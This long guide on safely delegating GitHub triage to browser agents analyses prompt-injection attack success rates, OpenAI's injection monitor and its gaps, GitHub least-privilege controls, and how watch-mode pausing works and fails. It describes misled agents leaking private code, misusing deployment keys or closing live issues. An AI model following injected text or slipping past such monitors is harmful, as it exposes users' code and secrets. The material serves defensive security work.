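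Safeguards also differ between tests. In the Gray Swan comparison, Anthropic's models ran without their special protections against injection, while other companies' models ran in their public versions, which may or may not have had such protections. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions that targeted particular models. Those models tend to do worse on the attacks, so Anthropic leaves them out of its latest comparison.

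Comparisons between models are most reliable when both are run on the same test, at the same time, with the same attacks. The comparisons of Sol with Astra on the enlarged Gray Swan set and of Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 in the browser test come close to this. In both cases, the newer model was far more resistant.

### From one attempt to twenty

A low success rate per attempt can still produce a high total risk, because an attacker can post more than one comment. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0377)^20, or about 54%.

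Assuming that attempts are independent makes this figure too high for the kind of repeated attempts that laboratories measure. At Sol's rate of 3.1% on one attempt, 38% of attacks would succeed within 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The gap widens with more attempts. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would be 38% and 99%. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, by which point independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded.

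This is because successes cluster. Some situations are easy to exploit and in others every attempt fails, so after repeated failures the next attempt will probably fail too. In the browser test, for example, the 3.70% attack success rate against Opus 5 amounts to about 48 successes in 1,290 attempts, all in 11 of the 129 environments. More than 40% of the attempts in those 11 environments succeeded.

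The average rate therefore describes almost no actual situation the developer will face. In the GitHub job, the agent may ignore everything strangers write, or a well-known trick may work nearly half the time. Clustering also helps an attacker who already knows which wording works on a particular agent. That attacker's chance of success is higher than the average, and they may need only one comment.

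### The injection monitor and its false alarms

A second system can look for hostile text that the model might follow, and stop the agent when it finds any. Operator's injection monitor examined each screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible attack. The user then saw a warning and chose whether to continue.

The monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions, a recall of 99%. OpenAI described the one it missed as borderline and said that it had not worked on Operator. Because the sample is so small, the true recall for attacks of this kind could be as low as about 93%. The monitor also raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or about one in 300.

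Hostile screens are even rarer than the monitor's false alarms, so most alarms would be false. If 1 screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would almost certainly catch it, but it would also flag about 34 harmless screens, so only about 1 alarm in 35 would be real. OpenAI reported a precision of 90% on its test set, meaning that nine alarms in ten were real, but precision depends on how common attacks are in the set. If 1 screen in 100 were hostile, three alarms in four would be real at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

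A tidying job that took the agent through 100 screens would have a 29% chance of at least one false alarm, if alarms were independent. That interruption is tolerable, but the developer would learn from experience that the alarms mean nothing, and the monitor only works if its user takes a real one seriously. The monitor might well raise more false alarms on a security project's issue tracker than on ordinary shopping and email pages, because the issues may discuss and quote prompt injections.

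After a red-teaming session uncovered new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. The 99% figure may not hold against attacks that are still undiscovered, since the monitor had been missing about one attack in five until the testers found the gap. If criminals had found it first, OpenAI could have fixed it only after noticing the problem.

### Is partial protection enough?

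Simon Willison, a programmer who writes regularly about prompt injection, argues in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that protection of this kind fails against determined attackers. He was responding to Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, who had called the problem unsolved and expected adversaries to spend significant time and resources on it. Willison thinks that effort is why guardrails are not a credible solution. Attackers search for the case that works, however obscure, so in application security "99% is a failing grade". He worries that "defence in depth", which means stacking several imperfect safeguards, gives people a false sense of security.

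OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate either. It argues that each layer of defence stops some attacks and makes the rest harder to carry out. The company uses its own automated attacker to find new attacks, then trains the model against them and updates the other safeguards, ideally before criminals find the same weakness. It can also watch for attacks across all its users and block a campaign once it recognises one.

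Anthropic's results with the stronger Shade attacker support both positions. Prompt injection probes cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, a reduction of about four-fifths. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker got through at least once in all 40 scenarios. The same probes helped much less with Sonnet 5 answering without step-by-step reasoning, where they only reduced the rate from 40.30% to 37.51%. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards as if they were independent would be a mistake, because wording that gets past the model may also get past the probe.

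The 40 out of 40 result matters less if a real attacker would get far fewer than 200 attempts. Anthropic thinks they would, since attackers don't know exactly how their target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This argument is good for attempts on a victim, but weaker for rehearsals on the attacker's own account. The provider might notice rehearsals too, though they would be harder to tell from a developer's honest tests.

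Willison likes OpenAI's rapid response because a company that sees attacks on all its users can shorten the time a new attack works, but he points out that this doesn't help people who fall victim before the fix. He also objects to leaving users to decide when an agent may safely use their accounts. OpenAI recommends keeping the agent signed out when a task doesn't require an account, and giving it specific instructions, since a broad request makes it easier for hostile text to influence the agent.

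The two positions lead to different decisions depending on how much harm one successful attack could do. If the worst outcome is a set of wrong labels, cutting the attack success rate from 27.0% to 8.5% is well worthwhile, and the developer can fix the remaining wrong labels. If the agent's session can reach the keys that deploy software to thousands of customers, an attacker has good reason to spend weeks finding one comment that works. No published attack success rate is low enough to justify leaving those keys within the agent's reach.

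## Limiting what the agent can reach and change

The surest way to protect a deployment key from a misled agent is to give the agent no way to reach it. The developer can restrict access through five decisions, which are easiest to make in this order: whether the task needs an account at all, which account to use, what role that account should have, which websites the agent may open, and which changes GitHub should refuse even from a signed-in user.

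### Whether the task needs an account

Anyone can read the issues in a public repository without signing in, so an agent could look for duplicates in a signed-out browser and list each probable duplicate with its original. The developer would then check the list and close the duplicates. This takes longer than delegating the whole job, but the agent has no signed-in session for an attacker to misuse while it reads strangers' comments.

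ChatGPT Atlas had a logged-out mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* listed as a safeguard. In this mode, the agent did not use existing cookies and was not signed in to any account unless the user specifically approved it, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. The mode disappeared with Atlas, but a user can get much the same effect in ChatGPT's cloud browser or the desktop app's built-in browser after clearing any sign-ins left from earlier tasks.

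A signed-out agent can still do some harm. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went through a public form. A hostile comment could also distort the agent's list, or cause the agent to send out something the developer had typed into the conversation. Signing out also doesn't work when the repository is private or the agent has to make the changes itself.

### A separate profile and a separate account

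If the agent has to sign in to an account, the developer can still limit its access to others by running it in a new browser profile, which has its own cookies. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts, such as banking and healthcare. If the profile is signed in only to GitHub, an agent that obeys a hostile comment cannot open the developer's Gmail to fetch a password reset code.

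In a separate browser profile, the agent still has the same rights on GitHub as in the developer's everyday browser. To reduce them, the developer needs a second GitHub account with access to only the one repository. (GitHub's terms limit how many free accounts a person may hold, so the team should check them.) A second account also puts the agent's comments and closed issues under a different name, which makes them easier to find later.

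Anthropic's advice would rule out much of the GitHub job as most developers would set it up. The company tells users to avoid sites with content from unknown users, which makes up most of a public issue tracker. It also strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome in work accounts that hold sensitive company data. A second account with no access to private code would keep the agent away from that data but would still expose it to hostile text in the issues.

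Remote and built-in browsers also keep their cookies separate from the user's everyday profile. However, OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may suggest Chrome in its desktop app when the Codex extension could use an existing signed-in session. If the developer accepts, the agent works in the everyday profile.

### Signing in without showing the model the password

At launch, tasks in OpenAI's cloud browser stopped if a website required a login. The company added a secure sign-in form on August 25, 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

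The agent pauses when it reaches a supported sign-in page. A second model checks for signs of phishing in the request and in the place where the user's details will go. The user can look at the web address, a preview of the form and the live page before typing anything. The username and password go to the remote browser without passing through the model, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not store them.

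A model that never receives a password cannot repeat it in a comment or type it into a fake login page. A password typed into an ordinary page may be readable by the agent even when the screen shows only dots. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study, found that agents in some browsers could read masked input, including passwords.

The form protects only the password, and the agent stays signed in after the task. To end the session, the developer has to clear GitHub's cookies in the cloud browser's settings, which makes sense after every job. The password manager 1Password similarly fills in logins for Claude so that passwords and one-time codes never reach the model, but the resulting session gives Claude just as much access.

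The form does not always work. In the MacStories test, some sites blocked the login, and in other cases the reviewer had to take over the browser but found the controls frozen. A frustrated user may be tempted to paste the password into the chat, which OpenAI tells users never to do.

### The lowest role that can do the job

GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles for a repository that an organisation owns, from least to most access: read, triage, write, maintain and admin. The triage role is enough for most of the tidying job. An account with this role can apply existing labels, mark duplicates, and close or reopen anyone's issues. It cannot push code, create labels, delete issues or merge a pull request (a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the code). It also cannot change the repository's settings, which requires the admin role, so the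 developer would have to do that part of the job.

The write role gives an agent much more access than the triage role. It covers the code, the automated jobs and their stored secrets, so an agent with this role could use the deployment keys. A low role limits what an agent can change far more than what it can leak, because even the read role lets an account copy all the code in a private repository.

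An organisation's owners can set a minimum level of access for all members across all repositories. That minimum could give the agent's account more access than the developer intended. Inviting the account as an outside collaborator on one repository avoids the problem.

An account's role applies in every browser, and authenticating again does not raise it. But because the role belongs to the account, an agent in an administrator's session has the admin role even for a small task.

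Repositories that belong to a personal account have only two permission levels, owner and collaborator, according to GitHub's *Permission levels for a personal account repository*. Every collaborator on a private repository can push code and merge pull requests. GitHub suggests moving the repository to an organisation for finer control.

### Which websites the agent may use

A browser rule called the same-origin policy normally stops a script on one site from reading the user's data on another. But an agent that reads both sites can carry data between them. The University of Washington researchers used this to steal data across sites in ChatGPT Atlas. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet browser also met the preconditions for the attack, provided that a prompt injection succeeded.

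Site permissions reduce this risk by limiting where the agent can go. OpenAI's cloud browser has three settings. With "always ask", the default, the user decides whether to allow each new website. With "auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe. "Always allow" lets the agent open every site, and OpenAI recommends against it. The user can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting. For the tidying job, the developer could keep "always ask", allow github.com and decline everything else. "Auto approve" is weaker because an attacker can put a page on a reputable site.

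Claude in Chrome combines controls on site access with approval of actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains that, in the Cowork side panel, "manually approve" makes Claude ask before each action. The user can then allow only that action or everything on the website. Under "automatically approve", the panel's default, Claude checks its own actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. "Skip all approvals" turns off both the routine requests and the automatic check. A few actions, such as downloading a file or granting an authorisation, need explicit approval even when a site has standing permission. Companies on Team and Enterprise plans can also restrict Claude to a list of approved sites, which is the closest of these options to a firm boundary.

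Google designed Gemini in Chrome to work out which sites are relevant to each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins (an origin is roughly a site's address, such as https://github.com). The agent can read from origins in the first set, and can read, click and type on those in the second. A separate check, which receives no content from untrusted pages, decides whether an origin is relevant enough to add. If a page includes an advertisement from an unrelated origin, Chrome does not show the advertisement to the model. Data from the permitted sites can then go only to sites where the agent may act.

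Google's first release tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not yet separate sites the agent could only read from sites where it could act. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a password saved in Google Password Manager.

As with Codex, permission for github.com under any of these settings covers every page there, so an agent confined to that site could still copy private code into a public comment.

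### Changes that GitHub itself can refuse

A server-side limit is one that the website enforces, whatever the agent or its user does. GitHub has several, but some exempt administrators, and an administrator, or an agent in the owner's session, can switch others off.

GitHub's **sudo mode** requires fresh authentication for some actions, which stops an agent in the owner's session only until the owner authenticates. It covers new SSH keys and tokens, organisation invitations, changes to rulesets, and webhooks, which send data to an outside address when something happens in a repository. GitHub's list of covered actions, which it says is incomplete, does not include deleting a repository, making it public or editing deployment secrets, so the developer cannot count on a prompt before any of these.

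The two-hour exemption applies per browser session. An agent working in the developer's everyday profile may therefore benefit from a password the developer entered an hour earlier for something else, while an agent in a remote browser would not. For this reason, the developer should make sensitive changes in their own browser and decline to authenticate in the agent's. This takes some attention because a sudo prompt in the middle of a task looks much like an ordinary login.

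Some companies control their employees' GitHub accounts through Enterprise Managed Users. These employees get no sudo prompts, because GitHub holds no credentials for them. Their company can instead require a fresh login through its own identity provider, a feature GitHub offers as a public preview.

**Protected branches.** A branch is a parallel version of the code, and teams usually deploy from the main one. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a protection rule by default prevents people from deleting the branch or force-pushing to it, which can overwrite its history. The rule can also require reviewed pull requests. Administrators are exempt by default, so the rule won't stop an agent in an administrator's session unless the team selects "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". Even then, the agent could open the settings page and remove the rule.

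Rulesets are a newer alternative. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, the team chooses which roles, teams or apps may bypass each one, and should leave administrators off that list. Changing a ruleset requires sudo mode, so an agent in an administrator's session would be asked to authenticate before it could remove one, unless the administrator had authenticated in that session within the past two hours. Organisation-wide rulesets are stronger because someone who administers only one repository cannot edit them. A push ruleset can also block changes to particular files, including those that define the automated jobs. Private repositories need a paid plan for any of these protections.

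**Review by another person** is the limit that holds up best when the agent uses the owner's session. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states that authors cannot approve their own pull requests. If the agent proposes a change as the developer, someone else has to approve it, and the developer's password does not change that. The rule must also apply to administrators, who can otherwise merge without approval.

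Review works less well when the pull request comes from a stranger, because the agent can approve it in the developer's name. If the team requires only one approval, a misled agent could then merge malicious code. Requiring two approvals prevents the agent from doing this on its own. So does giving the account a role below write access, because its approvals then don't count.

An agent could also add code to a pull request after a colleague has approved it. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a team can guard against this by canceling existing approvals whenever the proposed changes are altered, or by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push. GitHub considers the first option safer for this purpose.

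Deployments have a similar control. Before 2023, a designated reviewer could start a deployment to a protected environment, such as the live servers, and approve it themselves. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced an option that requires a different reviewer to approve it. An agent in the developer's session can then start a deployment but cannot approve it. An administrator can turn the option off, so it is most reliable when the agent's account has a lower role.

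**Narrowly scoped tokens.** GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends fine-grained tokens, which the owner can limit to specific repositories, permissions and a set period. A token for the tidying job could allow changes to issues in one repository without giving access to its private code. No role allows that combination. Older "classic" tokens give access to every repository the user can access.

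A token limits only the program that uses it. An agent working in the owner's browser session has the owner's full rights, however narrow the token is, and could even create a broader token if the owner had recently authenticated. Fine-grained tokens do not yet work for outside collaborators, so the second account described above would need a classic token, which is acceptable if the account can reach only one repository.

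### Eight actions on GitHub

The table shows how these limits apply to an organisation's private repository. The first two actions are part of the tidying job, and the rest are ones an agent might take by mistake or under an attacker's influence.

| Action | Data it could expose | How far the team can undo it | Lowest role | Limit that would stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment on an issue | Anything the agent copies into the comment | They can delete the comment, but not copies that people have read or received by email | Read | No GitHub sign-in |
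| Close another person's issue as a duplicate | None | Fully, by reopening it | Triage | An account with the read role |
| Push code to the main branch | Any secret in the new code | They can reverse the code, but not the effects of a deployment | Write | A ruleset requiring a reviewed pull request, with no bypass for administrators |
| Edit an automated deployment job | Deployment secrets | They can reverse the edit, but must replace any exposed secret | Write | An account with the triage role, or a push ruleset covering the job files |
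| Invite a collaborator | The whole repository | They can withdraw access, but the person keeps any copy | Admin | An account below admin |
| Create a personal access token | Up to everything the account can reach | They can revoke the token, but not recover copied data | None | Sudo mode, unless the owner authenticated in that session within the past two hours |
| Make the repository public | All its code and history | They can make it private again, but copies remain | Admin | An account below admin |
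| Delete the repository | None | Often within 90 days, but without team permissions | Admin | An account below admin, or an organisation policy against deletion |

An agent with a triage account could do only the first two of these things to the repository. It could also create a token, but a token never has more rights than its owner. For this job, choosing the right account restricts the agent more than any other single limit.

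Deleting a repository is often easier to repair than making a private one public. GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository* gives a 90-day period for restoring it, with an exception for repositories that still have linked copies, known as forks. If a private repository was public for even ten minutes, anyone who found it may have copied it.

To prevent accidental deletion, GitHub makes the user click through warnings and type the repository's name, as its *Deleting a repository* explains. This makes a person stop and check, but an agent can easily read the name off the page and type it. An organisation can instead stop repository administrators from deleting repositories.

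### Browser, connected app or pull request

OpenAI advises users to choose a connected app over the browser whenever the app supports the task. A connected app lets ChatGPT exchange data with a service directly, through a fixed set of actions. If the app can label and close issues but cannot change a repository's visibility, the agent cannot use it to make private code public. Using an app also avoids the risk that the agent will click the wrong button after a page's layout shifts.

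ChatGPT's app permissions include "always ask", which makes ChatGPT ask before reading or changing anything, and "allow read actions", which makes it ask only before changes. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, these settings do not alter the access that the service has granted. The developer should therefore check which repositories and permissions the app requests from GitHub before connecting it. Prompt injection also remains a risk with an app, because the agent still reads what strangers have written in the issues.

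Having the agent propose changes to code or other files through a pull request is safer than letting it edit the main branch. An account with only the read role can propose changes from its own copy of the repository, if the team allows this. The reviewer sees exactly which lines would change, and the main branch doesn't change until someone merges the proposal. On a public repository, though, everyone can see the proposal as soon as the agent opens it, so review comes too late to stop a leak.

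A pull request cannot change the repository's settings, or close an issue when a person has to judge whether it is a duplicate. For the tidying job, the developer could use a connected app with access to one repository, or a separate browser profile with a triage account if the app lacks a function the job needs. The few settings that have to match the team's other projects need the admin role, and changing them by hand will probably take less time than making it safe for an agent to change them.

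## How pausing on loss of focus works

An agent with a triage account can still do a lot of damage if nobody is watching. If it misunderstands what the team means by "stale", it could close hundreds of live issues during the developer's lunch break. OpenAI built watch mode for this kind of situation. It pauses the agent when the user leaves a sensitive site.

To pause on loss of focus, the software has to determine whether a site is sensitive, detect when the user leaves, stop the agent's loop, and resume it when the user returns.

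### Three versions of watch mode

Operator's watch mode paused the agent when the user "becomes inactive or navigates away from the page", according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) gave email and financial services as examples of sites where watch mode applied. "The page" probably meant the one showing Operator at work, since Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's computers and the user followed it through a web page.

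In ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, watch mode required the user to stay in the ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI said that once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on "for the rest of the trajectory", meaning until the end of the run. This closed a gap, because an agent that has read private email still has the text when it moves on to an ordinary website, and a misled agent might post it there. But this version applied only to the agent's visual browser. ChatGPT agent could also read pages as text and get data from connected apps, and OpenAI did not describe watch mode as covering those.

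The third version came with ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025. In the post that Willison quotes, Stuckey said the agent would pause "if you move away from the tab with sensitive information". In his work email, Orland saw a notice that ChatGPT would "only work while you view the tab". Neither text mentions inactivity, so this version may not have paused when a user left the tab open and walked away.

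### Deciding that a site is sensitive

When Operator paused in Gmail, its warning named the site as mail.google.com, which suggests that OpenAI identified sensitive sites by host name. In March 2025, OpenAI added the same check to the version of the model it offered to developers. Microsoft also offers that model, and Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* has the most detailed public description of the check.

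After each action, the developer's program sends a new screenshot and can include the address of the current page. If the service recognises the address as a sensitive domain, it attaches a warning to the next action the model proposes. The program must acknowledge the warning before the agent can continue. Microsoft tells developers to make sure a person is actively monitoring the agent at that point, but leaves the method to them. A careless developer could write a program that acknowledges every warning automatically.

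The domain check also needs the page's address. Screenshots in Microsoft's sample program leave out the address bar, so a program that doesn't send the address separately gets no warning about sensitive domains.

A list of host names is a crude way to identify risk. It would probably miss a company's own GitLab server, whose address few outsiders know. On GitHub, the public issues and the page for deleting a repository are both on github.com, so a rule based on the host name has to cover both or neither. A more precise rule could use the rest of the address to treat only the settings pages as sensitive. OpenAI has referred to a signed-in account as a sensitive context, which suggests that ChatGPT agent used more than the host name, but OpenAI has not documented how the agent detected sensitive contexts.

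None of OpenAI's published examples for watch mode is a code host, and Willison saw no pause when he tried Atlas on GitHub. A developer therefore could not have counted on it for the tidying job.

The check can also come too late. The early developer model returned one action at a time, so the program received the warning before the agent did anything on the sensitive page. OpenAI has since moved developers to a tool that can return several actions together. The first might open a sensitive site and the second might click a button there before the program reports the new address. A program can prevent this by doing its own check of the address before every action.

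### Detecting that the user has left

A web page has no direct way of telling whether anyone is looking at it, but browsers provide three indirect signals.

The HTML standard defines a page's visibility as either "visible" or "hidden". A page is hidden when it is in a background tab or a minimised window. Some browsers also report a page as hidden when another window covers it completely.

The window that has focus is the one that receives the user's typing. A page loses focus as soon as the user clicks in another window, even if the page stays in full view. Clicking in the browser's address bar can have the same effect.

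Idle time is the time since the user last touched the mouse or keyboard. A page can measure this itself, but only from input directed at that page. Chrome and related browsers also support Idle Detection, a draft standard that covers the whole device and reports when the screen locks. A page needs the user's permission to use it and can't set an idle threshold below 60 seconds. Mozilla and Apple have declined to support it because of privacy concerns. Chrome offers extensions a similar signal, with a minimum threshold of 15 seconds.

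| What the user does | Page visibility | Window focus | Idle time for the whole device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to another tab | Hidden | Lost | Active |
| Changes to another application | Visible, unless the user minimises the browser or, in some browsers, the other window covers it completely | Lost | Active |
| Works in another window on a second screen | Visible | Lost | Active |
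| Locks the computer | Hidden in most browsers | Usually lost | Locked |
| Looks away without touching anything | Visible | Kept | Idle once the time limit has passed |

Each signal fails in a different way. With page visibility, the agent continues while the user is doing something else on a second screen. With window focus, it stops even if the user is watching closely and taking notes in another window. An input timer on the page tends to stop the agent for the most careful users, because someone who is only watching has no reason to touch the mouse. No signal in the table shows within a few seconds that the user has looked away.

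OpenAI has not documented which signals Operator used or how long a user could be inactive before it paused. OpenAI's wording suggests that Operator used page visibility to detect when the user left the page and an input timer to detect inactivity. Atlas was itself a browser, so it could tell which tab was active without relying on signals meant for web pages. It is also unclear from OpenAI's descriptions whether switching to another application counted as leaving the tab.

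For an agent in a remote browser, the signal that the user has left has to come from the user's device, since the page on the remote machine stays open whatever the user does. If the device loses its connection, it may never send that signal. In a safer design, the device would send regular messages while the user is present, and the agent would pause when the messages stop. OpenAI has not said which approach it took.

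An agent on the user's own computer can produce the signals itself. Microsoft's sample program brings the agent's page to the front before every action, which could make the page visible again after the user has moved to another tab. An agent that moves the computer's mouse pointer may also reset the device's idle timer. A developer adding a pause to such a program has to distinguish the agent's activity from the person's. Microsoft suggests collecting "user impression data", meaning evidence that a person is engaging with the application.

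### Stopping the loop

The model can only propose actions, so the pause belongs in the program that carries them out. Before each action, the program checks whether the user is still present. If not, it holds the action back.

Suppose that watch mode covered GitHub and that the agent was about to post a comment that mistakenly included private code. The following timeline assumes that:

- the agent uses a remote browser, and a message from the user's device takes 0.2 seconds to reach the program that runs it;
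- the agent's request takes 0.1 seconds to reach GitHub, which publishes the comment 0.3 seconds later;
- the program waits 1.5 seconds after a click before taking a screenshot, as Microsoft's sample does;
- the model takes 3 seconds to choose its next action.

Apart from the 1.5-second wait, these are illustrative figures and not measurements of any product.

| Time in seconds | What happens |
| --- | --- |
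| 0.0 | The agent clicks "Comment", and the browser sends the request |
| 0.1 | The request reaches GitHub |
| 0.2 | The user changes to another tab |
| 0.4 | GitHub publishes the comment and starts notifying subscribers, and the pause message reaches the program |
| 1.5 | Without the pause, the program would take a new screenshot |
| 4.5 | Without the pause, the agent would take its next action |

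The pause takes effect about four seconds before the next action, as intended, but it cannot undo the comment already posted. The program would have to delete the comment in a separate step, and by then subscribers may have the code in their email. If the user had left a tenth of a second before the click, the comment would still have been posted, because the pause message would not have arrived in time.

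If the user walks away with the page open, an inactivity limit takes much longer to pause the agent. With a limit of 60 seconds and one action every 4.5 seconds, the agent could take another 13 actions before pausing.

The kind of script that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra makes the problem worse. Suppose a script closes 40 issues, one every half second, and the user leaves just after the second one closes. If the program checks whether the user is still there only between calls to the model, the script closes the other 38 over the next 19 seconds. To stop it sooner, the developer would have to build the check into the functions the script uses to click and type.

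Even an agent that pauses promptly can leave a change half made. An agent with administrator rights might remove a branch protection rule to correct something, intending to restore it in the next step. If the user changes tabs between the two steps, the main branch stays unprotected until the user comes back. With a triage account, the worst result is fairly mild, such as an issue that has lost its old label and not yet received the new one. Letting the agent finish a short group of related steps before it pauses can prevent this, but it also lets an agent finish something harmful.

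### Resuming

When a user returned, Operator warned that the site handled sensitive data and suggested expanding the view of the agent's browser. The user could choose "Keep paused" or "Monitor task". It seems that the agent restarted only when the user chose to supervise it, not simply when they returned to the page. Clicking "Monitor task" showed that somebody was there at that moment, but not that they kept watching.

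The page may have changed during the pause, as it did while the Atlas agent waited for Orland's approval. The program should therefore discard the action it held back, take a new screenshot and let the model choose again. Similarly, OpenAI's current sample code checks immediately before an approved click whether the control has moved, and stops with an error if it has.

After a long pause, the signed-in session may also have expired. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT agent could not always continue where it left off after a user took over the browser, and might have to restart the run or prompt the user again. A week after Atlas launched, an update made pausing and resuming more reliable, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. The notes do not mention watch mode, so the fix may have been for the button that let users pause the agent themselves.

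### What the pause can prevent

At one action every 4.5 seconds, an agent could take 800 actions during an hour's lunch break. On a covered site, pausing the agent when the user leaves the page would limit it to whatever was already under way. The pause works equally well against a misapplied label and a theft of data, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the action as harmful.

The pause does nothing to prevent harm on sites it doesn't cover, or harm done while the page is open and the user fails to react in time. It is also weak against harm that takes a single step, since a misled agent can post a secret with one click while the user is looking at the page. OpenAI described watch mode and its other safeguards against mistakes as "speed bumps for potential attackers", which seems about right.

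For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also listed watch mode as a safeguard against users who ask for something harmful. It can't do much to stop them, because a departing contractor who wants to copy private code, for example, will be willing to watch the agent do it. At most, the pause limits how many such runs one person can supervise at a time.

OpenAI measured how often its agents asked for confirmation when they should have, but published no such figure for watch mode. Its system cards do not report how often the agent paused on sensitive sites, or how many mistakes users caught because they had to stay on the page. Their most relevant remark is that watch mode also covered the one prompt injection scenario that still worried OpenAI's reviewers.

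### The move to background work

OpenAI planned from the start for agents that work without a user watching. It anticipated "asynchronous task execution" in its launch post for Operator, and said in the system card for ChatGPT agent that it might revisit watch mode as its other safeguards developed.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and announced that it would retire Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to the new desktop app or, for help in Chrome, to the ChatGPT extension or sidebar.

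OpenAI added sign-in to the cloud browser on August 25 and told users in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* that they could now "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". This reversed the rule in watch mode, which required users to stay if they signed in to a sensitive account. According to the cloud browser's help page as of November 2026, a task can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and it pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

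Later products go further in the same direction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September 29 introduced "dots", always-on agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working on a user's goals between conversations. By late October, a dot could text its user about its progress.

OpenAI does not appear to have separately announced the end of watch mode. The feature ended along with the products that included it, although the help page for the discontinued ChatGPT agent still lists it.

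When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring that can also interrupt an agent. If the monitoring detects that the agent may have misunderstood its instructions, it may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can decide how to proceed. Unlike watch mode, this depends on software detecting that something has gone wrong.

### Whether any current product still pauses

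The cloud browser does not pause when the user leaves, but it is less certain whether OpenAI's desktop app does. On the cloud browser's help page, OpenAI describes the app's built-in browser as a place where users can inspect, follow and annotate pages as they work, but the page does not cover whether the agent stops when they switch tabs. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) reported that ChatGPT can work in the background across a computer's apps, as Claude Cowork can, which makes a general pause on loss of focus unlikely.

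Some agents in the user's own browser, such as Claude in Chrome, need the browser to stay open. This requirement is much weaker than a pause on loss of focus, because a browser can stay open for hours while the user is away. Some current browser agents may also pause when the user looks elsewhere, but a developer who wants to rely on such a pause should test for it.

OpenAI still checks for the user's presence in one unrelated feature, voice conversations running in the background on a phone. If a conversation no longer seems active, ChatGPT checks whether the user is still there and ends the session if nobody answers. The release notes don't describe a similar check for browser tasks.

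Microsoft also keeps the older approach in its instructions for developers, still telling them to have a person monitor the agent on sensitive domains. Anyone building a browser agent can add a pause on focus loss without OpenAI's help, because ordinary browsers provide the necessary signals.

### Choosing between the two designs

The argument for pausing is that every other safeguard can fail. Both the model and a monitor may fail to recognise that an action is risky, but if the agent stops whenever the user is away, the user at least has a chance to notice. Willison compared watch mode to driver assistance that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. He thought it reasonable in theory but wanted to see it work before counting it as a meaningful protection.

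The comparison also suggests a weakness. Hands on the wheel do not prove that the driver is watching the road, and an open tab is even weaker evidence that the user is watching the agent.

The main objection is practical. Orland wanted Atlas to go through his email while he did something else, and wrote that having to keep the tab in view "kind of ruined the point". If the developer has to watch an agent close forty issues at several seconds each, closing them by hand may be no slower. Pausing when the user leaves the conversation also conflicts with running several tasks at once, which Operator allowed, because a single window shows only one conversation at a time. As agents take on tasks that last for hours, few people will watch from beginning to end.

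OpenAI's *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* promotes the background design by describing users who start a task from a phone and check on it between meetings. OpenAI's developer guide from June 2026 also argues that interrupting less often can be safer. According to the guide, the safest default is for the agent to do as much safe work as it can and "pause exactly when the next action would create external risk". Pausing then lets the user focus on one decision instead of following every scroll and click, as watch mode requires.

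This works only if the agent or the program around it identifies the action as risky. An error that looks like routine work, such as closing a live issue as a duplicate, may not trigger a request. The same developer guide advises keeping a person in the loop for purchases, destructive actions and "authenticated flows", meaning tasks in signed-in accounts. Between confirmations, the cloud browser can work in a signed-in account with nobody watching, though OpenAI could reply that the confirmations keep the person in the loop.

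Background work is easier to justify when unattended mistakes would do little harm. With a triage account on one repository, the developer could reasonably let the agent label and close issues over lunch, because the team can reverse those changes. With an administrator's account, the time saved doesn't justify leaving the agent alone with the settings. A developer who has to use such an account in the cloud browser should stay in the conversation and stop the task before leaving, since the browser won't pause on its own.

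## Testing whether the pause starts on a given site

Without figures from OpenAI, the evidence on where watch mode started comes from people who tried its agents, three of whom described what they saw in 2025.

### Three observations from 2025

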